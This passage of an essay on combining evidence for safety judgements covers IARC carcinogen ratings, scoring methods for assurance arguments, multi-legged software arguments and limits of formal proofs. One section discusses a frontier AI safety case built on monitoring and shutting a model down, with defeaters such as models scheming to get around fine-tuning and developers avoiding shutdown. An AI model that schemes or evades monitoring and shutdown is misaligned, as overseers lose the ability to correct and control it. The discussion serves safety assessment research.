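The theorem still applies to an institution that collects only rankings, has no idea which modes are more reliable, and wants a mechanical rule that works for any set of rankings. Lehtinen thinks no algorithm can supply the missing judgements of reliability, and he advises such an institution to stop combining and find out more about the modes. He doubts that this position is common, but an institution can put itself there by choice. If teams can only rank the hypotheses on a release form, and cannot record how strongly the evidence favours one over another, the institution loses the information that would have broken the circle.

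### Adding things that can be added

Once the team has numbers, it still has to ask what their total measures. Suppose someone wants the combined length of several rods made of different metals. Vieland and Chang (2018), in *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement*, point out that adding their weights is valid arithmetic but gives the wrong quantity. They conclude that the inputs and the output must be on the same scale, and that this scale must measure the quantity we want to know.

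Even studies of the same kind can fail this requirement. Many scientists measure evidence with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Multiplying the p-values of independent studies, as one does with the probabilities of independent events, always overstates the evidence, because the product can never exceed the smaller value. If one study gives 0.04 and an independent repeat gives 0.90, the product is 0.036, so the evidence for an effect seems to have grown although the repeat found almost nothing.

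The same question applies to the scores in Lehtinen's table. A total of 1.9 is meaningful only if a score of 1 from the user trial represents as much support as a score of 1 from the inspection. Likelihood ratios from independent findings can be combined, because their product is another likelihood ratio. Lehtinen lists the lack of a shared form among the real problems of combining evidence. One mode of evidence may give an ordering, another an interval and a third a measure of fit, and they may not measure the same thing.

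### When a second kind of evidence is worth more

People put up with these difficulties because they expect varied evidence to confirm a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, other things being equal. Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger (2018), in *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*, call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Varied evidence is stronger because separate sources are unlikely to share a fault. If one thermometer reads high, it will read high again tomorrow, but there is no reason for a different instrument to be wrong in the same direction. Engineers who combine testing with proof rely on the same idea.

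The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, consider an instrument that may or may not work. With probability r it is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it ignores the truth and gives a positive report at random with probability a. They ask whether two positive reports confirm a hypothesis more if they come from one instrument or from two independent ones. When both reports concern the same consequence of the hypothesis, two instruments are better only if

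(1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1/2

Suppose a detector for a particular fault has only a 20 per cent chance of working, and a broken detector raises the alarm 20 per cent of the time. Two alarms from one detector are then stronger evidence of the fault than one alarm from each of two detectors. The two alarms from one detector have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 and raise a 10 per cent probability of the fault to 45 per cent, while the alarms from two detectors have a ratio of about 5.1 and raise it to only 36 per cent. A broken detector would seldom go off twice in a row, so the second alarm is good evidence that the detector works, and the first alarm then counts for more. If each detector has an 80 per cent chance of working, there is little left to learn about its reliability, and alarms from two detectors are far stronger evidence, with a ratio of 441 against 101 for two alarms from one.

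A second report of a symptom can even lower the probability of a fault. Suppose the fault has two possible symptoms, each present in 30 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones. An automated grader has an even chance of working, and a broken grader reports a symptom 90 per cent of the time. When the grader reports one symptom, the probability of the fault rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent. When it reports the other as well, the probability falls to 10.9 per cent. A grader that reports both symptoms is probably broken, and the second symptom adds too little support to make up for that.

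These exceptions depend on how instruments fail. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced random failure with systematic bias and found that the thesis held again. If a broken detector gives the same answer every time, repeating the test can't show whether it works, so a second detector is always better. This seems closer to most faulty software tests, which tend to make the same mistake on every run. But Claveau also found that the thesis can fail when sources are only partly independent, and partial independence is surely normal among colleagues who test the same model.

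Later work has not restored the simple version of the thesis. Fletcher and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which the thesis fails in many cases, but also an argument from voting theory for using diverse methods. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both older models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information, whereas real instruments are often poor but still useful.

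For a safety team, variety is therefore a good default when the sources are fairly reliable and likely to err in different ways. Variety is a weaker reason to add a source that nobody trusts. The tester's report is valuable beside the automated tests because she is unlikely to miss the same faults, whereas a second automated suite built from the same list of known faults probably would miss them too.

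### A table instead of a scale

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has for decades combined different kinds of evidence without a common scale. Since 1970 its panels have evaluated over a thousand chemicals, mixtures and habits to decide whether each can cause cancer. The preamble to its monographs (IARC, 2019) sets out how a panel should combine studies of cancer in people and in laboratory animals with mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent acts on the body.

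The panel first grades each stream of evidence by its own criteria. Evidence in humans is "sufficient" if the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding (the influence of some other factor) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the panel cannot rule those out. Animal evidence can be sufficient if, for example, tumours increase in two species, or in both sexes of one species in a well-conducted study. For mechanistic evidence, the panel looks for ten "key characteristics" of known human carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system, and notes whether the findings come from exposed people, human cells or other experimental systems.

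A table then turns the grades into an overall category. In simplified form:

| Category | Evidence that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Group 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans, *or* sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans |
| Group 2A, probably carcinogenic | Two of these, at least one involving people or human cells: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. *Or* strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with members already in Group 1 or 2A |
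| Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| Group 3, not classifiable | Most other combinations |

IARC's experts decided in advance which combinations of evidence are good enough, so nobody has to say how much animal evidence equals one epidemiological study, and a panel that dislikes a result cannot quietly change the weights. IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning, and that Group 3 is not a finding of safety. The categories describe only the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, so two agents in the same group may carry very different risks.

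Stegenga's theorem does not apply here, because the grades carry more information than rankings do. "Sufficient" has a fixed meaning, whatever the other streams show. Human evidence comes close to being a dictator when it is graded "sufficient", because that grade puts an agent in Group 1 regardless of the other streams. Below that grade, the other streams can decide the outcome.

They did so for perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a long-lasting chemical used in firefighting foams, food packaging and stain-resistant textiles. IARC had put it in Group 2B in 2014. In November 2023, 30 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon to reassess it (IARC, 2023). IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) gives their reasoning.

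The panel graded the human evidence as limited. Studies of four populations, some of them overlapping, had linked PFOA to kidney cancer, but studies of two others had not, and the evidence on testicular cancer came from only two studies. The animal evidence was sufficient because tumours had increased in rats of both sexes in one well-conducted study. The mechanistic evidence was strong in exposed people, who had weaker responses to vaccines, more infectious disease, and changes in the chemical marks that regulate genes. The panel put PFOA in Group 1 because the animal evidence was sufficient and the mechanistic evidence in exposed people was strong. It would have reached the same category even if the human cancer studies had been inadequate.

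The panel assessed a related chemical, PFOS, at the same meeting but placed it much lower, in Group 2B. The mechanistic evidence was again strong in exposed people, but the human cancer evidence was inadequate and tumours had increased only in female rats. A similar increase in male rats could have made the animal evidence sufficient, and under the table's rules, PFOS would then have skipped 2A and gone into Group 1. When rules combine evidence by category, a modest finding can change the verdict a great deal or not at all.

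### Criticisms of the cancer agency's rule

Some critics think the rule lets in too much. In *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), scientists at the consultancy Gradient argue that the panel overstated the evidence. They say the statistically significant animal results came mainly from benign tumours, and that the panel used the key characteristics as a checklist without properly considering the quality of the studies or their relevance to humans.

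IARC's written rules are more careful than a checklist. Panels are told to consider how well each study was designed, to emphasise findings in humans, and to treat oxidative stress with caution when it appears alone, since harmless substances can cause it too. A standard list also has a practical use. According to *The key characteristics concept*, the mechanistic literature on an agent may run to hundreds or thousands of studies, and a panel needs some way to organise them.

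Showing that a chemical suppresses the immune system does not show that it causes cancer by doing so. Wilde and Williamson (2024), in *The evidential role of the key characteristics of carcinogens*, recommend treating these key characteristics as hypotheses about mechanisms instead of as properties of carcinogens. A panel that followed this advice would have to ask whether each effect is part of a route to cancer.

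The philosopher Jon Williamson had earlier found the opposite fault, a case where the procedure could leave out relevant evidence. In *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* (2019), he examined IARC's 2018 evaluation of styrene, which manufacturers use to make polystyrene, and styrene-7,8-oxide, which forms when styrene oxidises. Animal evidence was sufficient for both. Human evidence was limited for styrene and inadequate for the oxide, so their preliminary ratings were 2A and 2B respectively.

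Those ratings contradict what the panel knew about the chemistry. By far the most plausible way for styrene to cause cancer is by turning into the oxide. If that is the only way, the oxide must be at least as likely to be carcinogenic as styrene is. But the procedure assessed each agent on evidence specific to it, and judged mechanistic evidence by the ten key characteristics. Acting through the oxide is not one of these characteristics, and Williamson found "no natural place" for it in the procedure. The final ratings were consistent only because other mechanistic evidence happened to raise the oxide to 2A.

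The agency has since given mechanistic evidence a larger role. *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* explains that panels used to consult it mainly to adjust a rating based on human and animal studies, and that since 2019 they have considered all three kinds of evidence together. That change alone would not have prevented the contradiction, because without strong mechanistic evidence the 2019 table still puts an agent with styrene's grades in 2A and one with the oxide's grades in 2B.

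A panel that noticed the problem could now choose a different category from the one in the table. In another part of the preamble, IARC acknowledges that its framework may not cover every relevant factor and allows this in exceptional cases if the panel gives a clear rationale.

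## Putting a number on confidence in a safety argument

IARC's panels only sort agents into categories, but many safety engineers want to calculate the probability that a system is safe, given everything in its safety argument. Such an argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones, for instance that engineers have found every hazard and that they have dealt with each one, until the smallest claims rest directly on evidence. Assessors give each of the smallest claims a number, then use a rule to combine the numbers at each step until they have one for the main claim.

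People can express their confidence more clearly with numbers than with words. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. The paper also cites the space shuttle Challenger as a warning about quantifying, because its managers relied on a risk estimate despite their engineers' concerns.

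A scoring method would at least let the release committee record the uneasy tester's doubt as a lower score for whichever claim it concerns. Whether that helps her depends on how lowering one score affects the total.

### Twelve methods, nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, checked how such totals behave. For *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they collected twelve scoring methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, in which an assessor divides each judgement among belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

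Most of the inventors had shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Two teams had gathered data from people. One had students judge small arguments, and the other surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the team's method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this.

One good example cannot show that a method is reliable, so Graydon and Holloway looked for bad results that would cast doubt on each method. They reproduced each published example where they could, then altered the case until the answer became implausible. They kept the inventors' formulas and weights, which made it hard for anyone to argue that they had misapplied the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three hardly count as successes, since two had no reproducible worked example and the third's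 example didn't lend itself to variation.

Their most detailed case concerns a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, in which an assessor gives each piece of evidence scores for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty that add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs, each with a sufficiency of 0.8, rule out the first 20. A fault analysis and some tests cover the last hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The method averages the hazards with equal weights, so the whole argument scores 0.801.

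| Version of the argument | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| All evidence sound | 0.801 |
| Proof about hazard 20 worthless | 0.765 |
| Operating history shows hazard 21 occurring too often | 0.777 |
| Proof worthless, and hazards 1 to 19 counted as one | 0.079 as printed, 0.555 recalculated |

In the second version, someone has entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so the proof shows nothing about the hazard and its sufficiency falls to 0.05. In the third, all the proofs are good, but operating records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than the safety limit allows. Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact pass mark, but they had rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Here uncertainty stays below 0.1, so the first three versions all pass. The tester's low score was lost among nineteen automated tests in the same way, but here the lost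 evidence is a record of the hazard actually happening.

The fourth version has the same system and evidence as the second but a different list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway report that regrouping the hazards cuts sufficiency to 0.079 and the argument fails. That figure looks like an arithmetic error. The three remaining hazards have values of 0.800, 0.050 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the old number of hazards, gives 0.079. With the correct figures, uncertainty is about 0.075 and the argument would probably still pass. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because changing how the hazards are listed lowers the score by more than a quarter.

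Other methods had different flaws. In a Bayesian network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the system is safe depends partly on confidence that the engineers have found all its hazards. Cutting confidence in the hazard list from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. An assessor could be nearly certain that the list was incomplete and still report 86 per cent confidence in the system. The network therefore does little to fill the main gap in strict Bayesian updating, which was the faults that nobody has listed.

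The SERENE project's manual describes a network that takes the frequency and severity of failures as separate inputs. Graydon and Holloway tried it on two systems. One has extremely rare catastrophes and frequent trivial failures, and the other has the reverse. Both have the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities, so the network rates them as equally safe, although their expected harm differs by a factor of at least 100,000.

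Another method rates a hazard log with a questionnaire. One of the questions is whether there is information on the competence of the staff. If the log is compiled and checked by two engineers whose employer has documented their long record of incompetence, the correct answer is yes, and confidence in the log comes out very high. Even if everyone involved knows the log is worthless, the questionnaire gives them no way to record that.

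Some methods were too harsh, such as Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski's formula, which in effect multiplies the confidence figures for the separate hazards. If an assessor is certain that engineers have dealt with four of twenty hazards, has very high confidence about thirteen and has high confidence about three, the formula still returns "very low confidence" in the system. It returns the same result when the assessor has almost no evidence about one hazard and is certain about the rest, so no pass mark could accept the first system and reject the second.

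Graydon and Holloway concluded that methods for quantifying confidence need further validation before anyone relies on them to justify putting a critical system into service. They suggested testing whether different assessors reach similar scores for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system score alike, and whether systems with lower scores have more accidents. Agreement between assessors alone would not be enough, since a method that always gave a rating of "medium confidence" would produce perfect agreement. Few of the papers stated what score would justify releasing a system, so a reader cannot tell whether 80 per cent is enough.

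Professionals who write safety arguments are also sceptical of quantifying confidence. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them. The interviewees usually relied on peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the argument with checklists. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) count 13 interviewees with a negative view of quantitative methods, five with no clear view and one with a positive view. The positive interviewee had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities.

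Even so, researchers keep proposing new methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, to propagate confidence through an entire argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses it to revise confidence while the system is running.

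### Check the argument, then calculate

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, think most of the trouble comes from calculating confidence too early. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that each claim follows from the claims beneath it together with a *side-claim*, which states the conditions under which the step holds. They also search for defeaters. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Assessors calculate confidence only after answering every defeater or accepting it as a negligible risk.

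This order matters a lot for informal evidence. The tester's unease would enter as a defeater and halt the process, whereas an averaging method would take a few points off a total. A company could still dismiss the unease by classing it as negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst consequences the doubt could have, falls below a threshold, and they say assessors usually make this judgement in words.

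The calculation itself depends on why an argument has several supporting claims. One of their examples is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run in service but that a fault might trigger. Testing gives the team 95 per cent confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply:

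doubt after both = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is therefore 99.5 per cent. But the step has a side-claim that testing and static analysis are different enough to fail independently. If the team is only 90 per cent sure of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again and get 89.5 per cent.

They also warn that at low levels of confidence, the assumption about independence matters more than the evidence. If testing and static analysis each give 49 per cent confidence, multiplying the doubts gives 74 per cent for the pair. The true figure could be as low as 49 per cent if both methods remove the same doubts, or as high as 98 per cent if they remove entirely different ones.

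The 89.5 per cent is hard to defend because testing alone gave 95 per cent, so a team that wanted a high score would do better to leave the static analysis out. If static analysis completely duplicates the tests, confidence should stay at 95 per cent, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence gives. Weighting that case at 10 per cent and independence at 90 per cent gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent. Multiplying 99.5 by 90 per cent amounts to assuming that the program certainly contains unreachable code if the methods are not independent.

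Whether 99.5 per cent is the right figure also depends on how confident the team was at the start. Suppose it was 90 per cent confident before running the static analysis and is 90 per cent confident based on the analysis alone. The analysis has then added no information, and by Bayes' theorem the combined figure should stay at 95. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to check beforehand how well each piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one, which would catch this extreme case. In less extreme cases, the formula still ignores the team's initial confidence.

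Multiplying doubts is one of seven rules in their report, each meant for a different relation between the supporting claims. They apply all seven to one example, with three claims held at 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence:

| How the three claims support the main one | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
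| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using confidence in each claim given the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risk | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

(The third rule needs two extra figures, set at 0.89 and 0.95.) Doubt in the main claim ranges from 45 per cent down to 0.3 per cent, depending on the rule. The structure of the argument should determine which row an assessor uses, but someone has to judge what that structure is. A mistake in that judgement can outweigh any care the team took over the confidence figures of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

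### How far the reply answers NASA

Bloomfield and Rushby state that their method is not susceptible to the counterexamples in the NASA report, and they repeat this in a revised version (2026). The claim holds up better for some counterexamples than for others.

The hazard list is their clearest success. They multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so confidence in Zhao's system is 89.9 per cent when the team is 99.9 per cent sure that it has found every hazard, 76.5 per cent when it is 85 per cent sure, and 0.09 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent sure. (They misquote the lowest NASA figure as 0.01 per cent, which doesn't affect the point.) They add that nobody would reach the last calculation, because reviewers could not have accepted such a doubtful side-claim as true.

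Bloomfield and Rushby use the same defence against Graydon and Holloway's example of one worthless proof among many good ones. They concede that their formulas are not particularly sensitive to one weak claim among many. With nineteen claims at 95 per cent and one at 5, the average is 90.5. In their approach, a reviewer would reject the weak claim, and the team would have to repair the argument before calculating anything. This is a good answer to the case as Graydon and Holloway built it, but it relies entirely on the reviewer to catch the fault, and the number contributes nothing. If the weak claim is just strong enough to pass review, at 70 per cent, say, and the other nineteen are at 99, the average is 97.6 and doesn't reveal the weakness. A reader could still find it by checking the individual scores, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

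Bloomfield and Rushby could have answered the objection about regrouping better. They take two claims at 95 and 50 per cent, which average 72.5, and split the first into ten claims at 95 per cent each, which raises the average to 90.9. They reply that arguments usually divide naturally, and that if a team cut one test campaign into ten, each part would inspire less confidence than the whole. This misses the objection, because Graydon and Holloway had divided the hazards, not the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's own table contains a better reply. If each claim is weighted by its share of the risk, the ten new claims get 5 per cent each and the total stays at 72.5. Choosing those weights takes judgement, but dividing a claim no longer changes the total.

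None of this provides the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby do not report testing whether different assessors would choose the same rule for the same argument, or whether the scores predict anything. Such tests are desirable because their earlier version of Assurance 2.0 used only two rules, adding the doubts and multiplying the confidences, which they now describe as "of limited utility" in general. They present the new calculation as an additional tool for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort, and those uses may require less validation.

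### An argument about a frontier AI model

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older rules to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The main claim was that releasing the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk. One part dealt with novel kinds of attack, which a developer cannot test for beforehand because nobody knows what they will look like. Instead, the developer would watch for them after release and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims supported this plan: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the company takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

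The confidence figures for the three were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts are then 52, 19 and 44 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so the first rule gives a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences gives 21.8 per cent. We can learn little about any real model from these totals, because Barrett and colleagues assumed the underlying inputs "for the sake of illustration". But the exercise shows how quickly overall confidence falls as components are added. The fragment, which is many times smaller than a full safety case, has seven components including the side-claims, and each needs about 99.3 per cent confidence for the overall figure to reach 95 per cent.

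When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example, they concluded that multiplying was exactly right, since each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded. The result, 21.8 per cent, is the probability of meeting all three deadlines. But the company can miss a deadline and still have the model offline within the week, for example if detection takes two days and revision takes three. Confidence in the seven-day claim should therefore be somewhat higher than 21.8 per cent. The rules can't be used to calculate how much higher, because they all treat each deadline as simply met or missed.

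Barrett and colleagues tried to find a better source of inputs by adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, the team gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little.

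They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published template for the cyber safety case. It rated seven of them 62 to 73 per cent likely to hold, including that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, that evaluators under pressure may bias their tasks, and that aggregated scores miss real capabilities. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (further training, which testers use to draw out hidden abilities). None of these estimates went into the 21.8 per cent.

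Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations between 4 and 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this reproducibility as a strength, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty instances of one model share their training and so probably their blind spots, whatever roles they play, and they could produce similar wrong answers every time. The trial on Metaculus is better evidence, but its questions had definite outcomes, and there is no set date on which anyone can check an estimate that "aggregated scores miss real capabilities".

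The list of defeaters looks more useful than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues found that numerical confidence was hard to establish, but that the work of producing it could still improve the safety case. They recommend including outsiders in the search for defeaters, because developers have a motive to find their own system safe. In one case they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A reviewer credited this partly to the evaluators' mindset, which lacked a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

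They also had difficulty assessing the risk from attacks that nobody can foresee, and no formula removes that difficulty. Assurance 2.0 calls for an assessment of any remaining doubt about the developer's monitoring, including how likely an attack is to escape it and how much harm it would do. But the developer monitors for novel attacks because it cannot foresee them, so there is little basis for that assessment. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that less depends on predicting the attack.

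### Favourable evidence that lowers confidence

A second favourable result does not always increase confidence in a safety argument, although the rule of multiplying doubts implies that it does. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They modelled an argument with two "legs", a run of tests without a failure and verification of the program against its specification.

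Their model was a Bayesian network, which, unlike most of the scoring methods, represents what the two legs, testing and verification, have in common. Programmers write the software from the specification, and testers use the same specification to derive their *oracle*, the procedure for deciding whether the software's response to each test is correct. If the specification is wrong, the software may be wrong in a way that the tests and the verification both miss. Littlewood and Wright worked through the model algebraically to see how confidence depended on the assumptions, rather than only calculating it for one set of numbers.

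In a reasonably plausible example, adding verification to testing cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it was with testing alone. Under other assumptions, adding verification lowered confidence even when its results were entirely favourable to the system.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the specification is sound and a 10 per cent chance that it is too weak, meaning it leaves out some dangerous behaviour. A system built from a sound specification has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and one built from a weak specification has a 50 per cent chance. Before any evidence arrives, the system therefore has an 86 per cent chance of being safe.

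If the specification is sound, safe systems always pass the tests and unsafe ones pass 10 per cent of the time. The engineers complete a proof for half of the safe systems and, because they occasionally make mistakes, for 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. If the specification is weak, every system passes the tests and every proof succeeds, because there is less to check.

| Evidence | Probability that the system is safe |
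|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| Tests passed | 93.6% |
| Proof completed | 89.3% |
| Tests passed and proof completed | 90.0% |

Either result alone should raise a team's confidence. But if the tests have already passed, a successful proof should lower it, because proofs succeed so easily when the specification is weak. The proof's success raises the probability of a weak specification from 11 to 20 per cent. It does little to offset this, because the tests had already ruled out most of the faults that a proof against a sound specification would catch. Similarly, Bovens and Hartmann's second symptom lowered the probability of a fault because it made it more likely that the grader was broken.

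Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts judging real systems would meet this effect. As Graydon and Holloway note, they also did not offer their network as a general way to score arguments. The team can use the network to decide what to look at next. In the invented example, a separate review establishing that the specification was sound would raise confidence from 90.0 to 99.9 per cent, while another thousand tests with the same oracle would not address the main worry. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar result with a network adapted from Littlewood and Wright's. They found that the quality of the oracle strongly affected how much the tests were worth, and that checking beforehand that the specification was testable made the test results more informative.

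Building a network of this kind requires someone who understands how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety argument doesn't record these dependencies, so no tool can derive the network from it. They admit that they made up the probabilities in their example, and they value such models mainly for exploring "what if" questions. This seems the right use, since the surprising result above depends on a guess about how often proofs succeed with a weak specification, and a different guess would remove it.

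### Two legs for nuclear software

When a nuclear plant depends on software for safety, for instance to shut down a reactor, Britain's nuclear regulator expects the operator to argue that the software is safe along two separate lines, called "legs". The regulator has long asked for both legs without requiring anyone to calculate how much confidence the two together justify. Inspectors applied this approach to the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B power station, which started up in 1995.

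One leg is *production excellence*. The operator shows that the developers followed good practice and recognised standards at every stage from specification to final tests. If assessors find a weakness, the operator has to do further work to compensate for it. The other leg is *independent confidence-building measures*. People independent of the developers examine the finished software, preferably with different tools and methods, and run or review tests of their own.

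The reasoning resembles the case for varied evidence. A good development process makes faults less likely but cannot show that the program has none. Examining the finished program can find faults that the process let through, but no examination covers everything. Because the operator needs both, extensive evidence about the process cannot make up for a missing independent examination, as it could if the two were averaged. The regulator also does not have to decide how many test results are worth one good code review.

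Inspectors expect two legs, but they still judge case by case how good each has to be, and two mediocre legs might satisfy the form of the rule. The legs can also be less independent than they look. Different teams with different tools are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but both may work from the same statement of what the software should do. If that statement omits a hazard, the developers can follow it faithfully, and the independent examiners can confirm that they did, without either group noticing the hazard.

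## Formal verification and the faults found outside the proof

A proof about a program supports few conclusions about the machine that runs it unless several things are right, including the statement of requirements.

### A short proof and its assumptions

Consider a routine that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, as programs do when they search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it:

midpoint(a, b) = (a + b) / 2, rounded down

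The specification requires the result to lie between the two numbers whenever a ≤ b. The proof starts from a ≤ b, which means that a + b is at least 2a and at most 2b, so half the sum lies between a and b. Rounding down cannot take the result below a, because a is a whole number.

Suppose the routine runs on a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, so that the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is 2,100,000,000, their sum doesn't fit. On most machines it wraps round to −194,967,296, and the routine returns −97,483,648. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to whole numbers of unlimited size, which the computer doesn't have.

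Good programmers have made this mistake. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, said in 2006 that it had contained the fault for about nine years before the fault broke someone's program and they complained. The same fault was in a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in a well-known textbook.

A proof about 32-bit numbers would have caught the fault, but it would still rely on things it does not check. The specification is weak, since a routine that always returned a would satisfy it and make the search very slow. The proof assumes that no other part of the program changes a or b during the calculation. It also relies on the proof checker to reject invalid proofs, the compiler to translate the program faithfully into machine instructions, and the chip to add correctly. Engineers use the term *trusted computing base*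 for the components that the guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover.

### Testing what others had proved

A few researchers have looked for faults in verified systems to find out whether these assumptions matter in practice.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the programs it produces behave as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it alongside ten other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong, so the team didn't need to specify what each program should do.

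Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, most of them in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. They also found faults in CompCert. Some were in its front end, the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not then cover. Others arose because the model of one processor did not limit a number to the 16 bits the real instruction has for it, much the same mistake as in the midpoint routine. But in about six years of processor time, they found no faults in CompCert's optimising stages that made a program give wrong results. The proof covered those stages, where the other compilers kept failing. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

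Pedro Fonseca and colleagues did something similar for distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree on shared data even when some of them crash. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the faults crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. They found none in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered.

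Both studies support using proofs and testing. The proofs seem to have removed the kind of fault they were meant to remove. The remaining faults clustered at the boundary between verified and unverified code, so testers know where to look. Fonseca's team built a toolkit for testing that boundary, and it automatically detects 13 of the 16 faults. A development team that stopped testing because of the proof would have left all 16 in the code.

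### A hunch about Wi-Fi

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the phone and router exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

About a decade later, the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef was putting off work on a different paper by rereading code he had read many times. By his own account, he noticed the line that installs the key when the third message arrives and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

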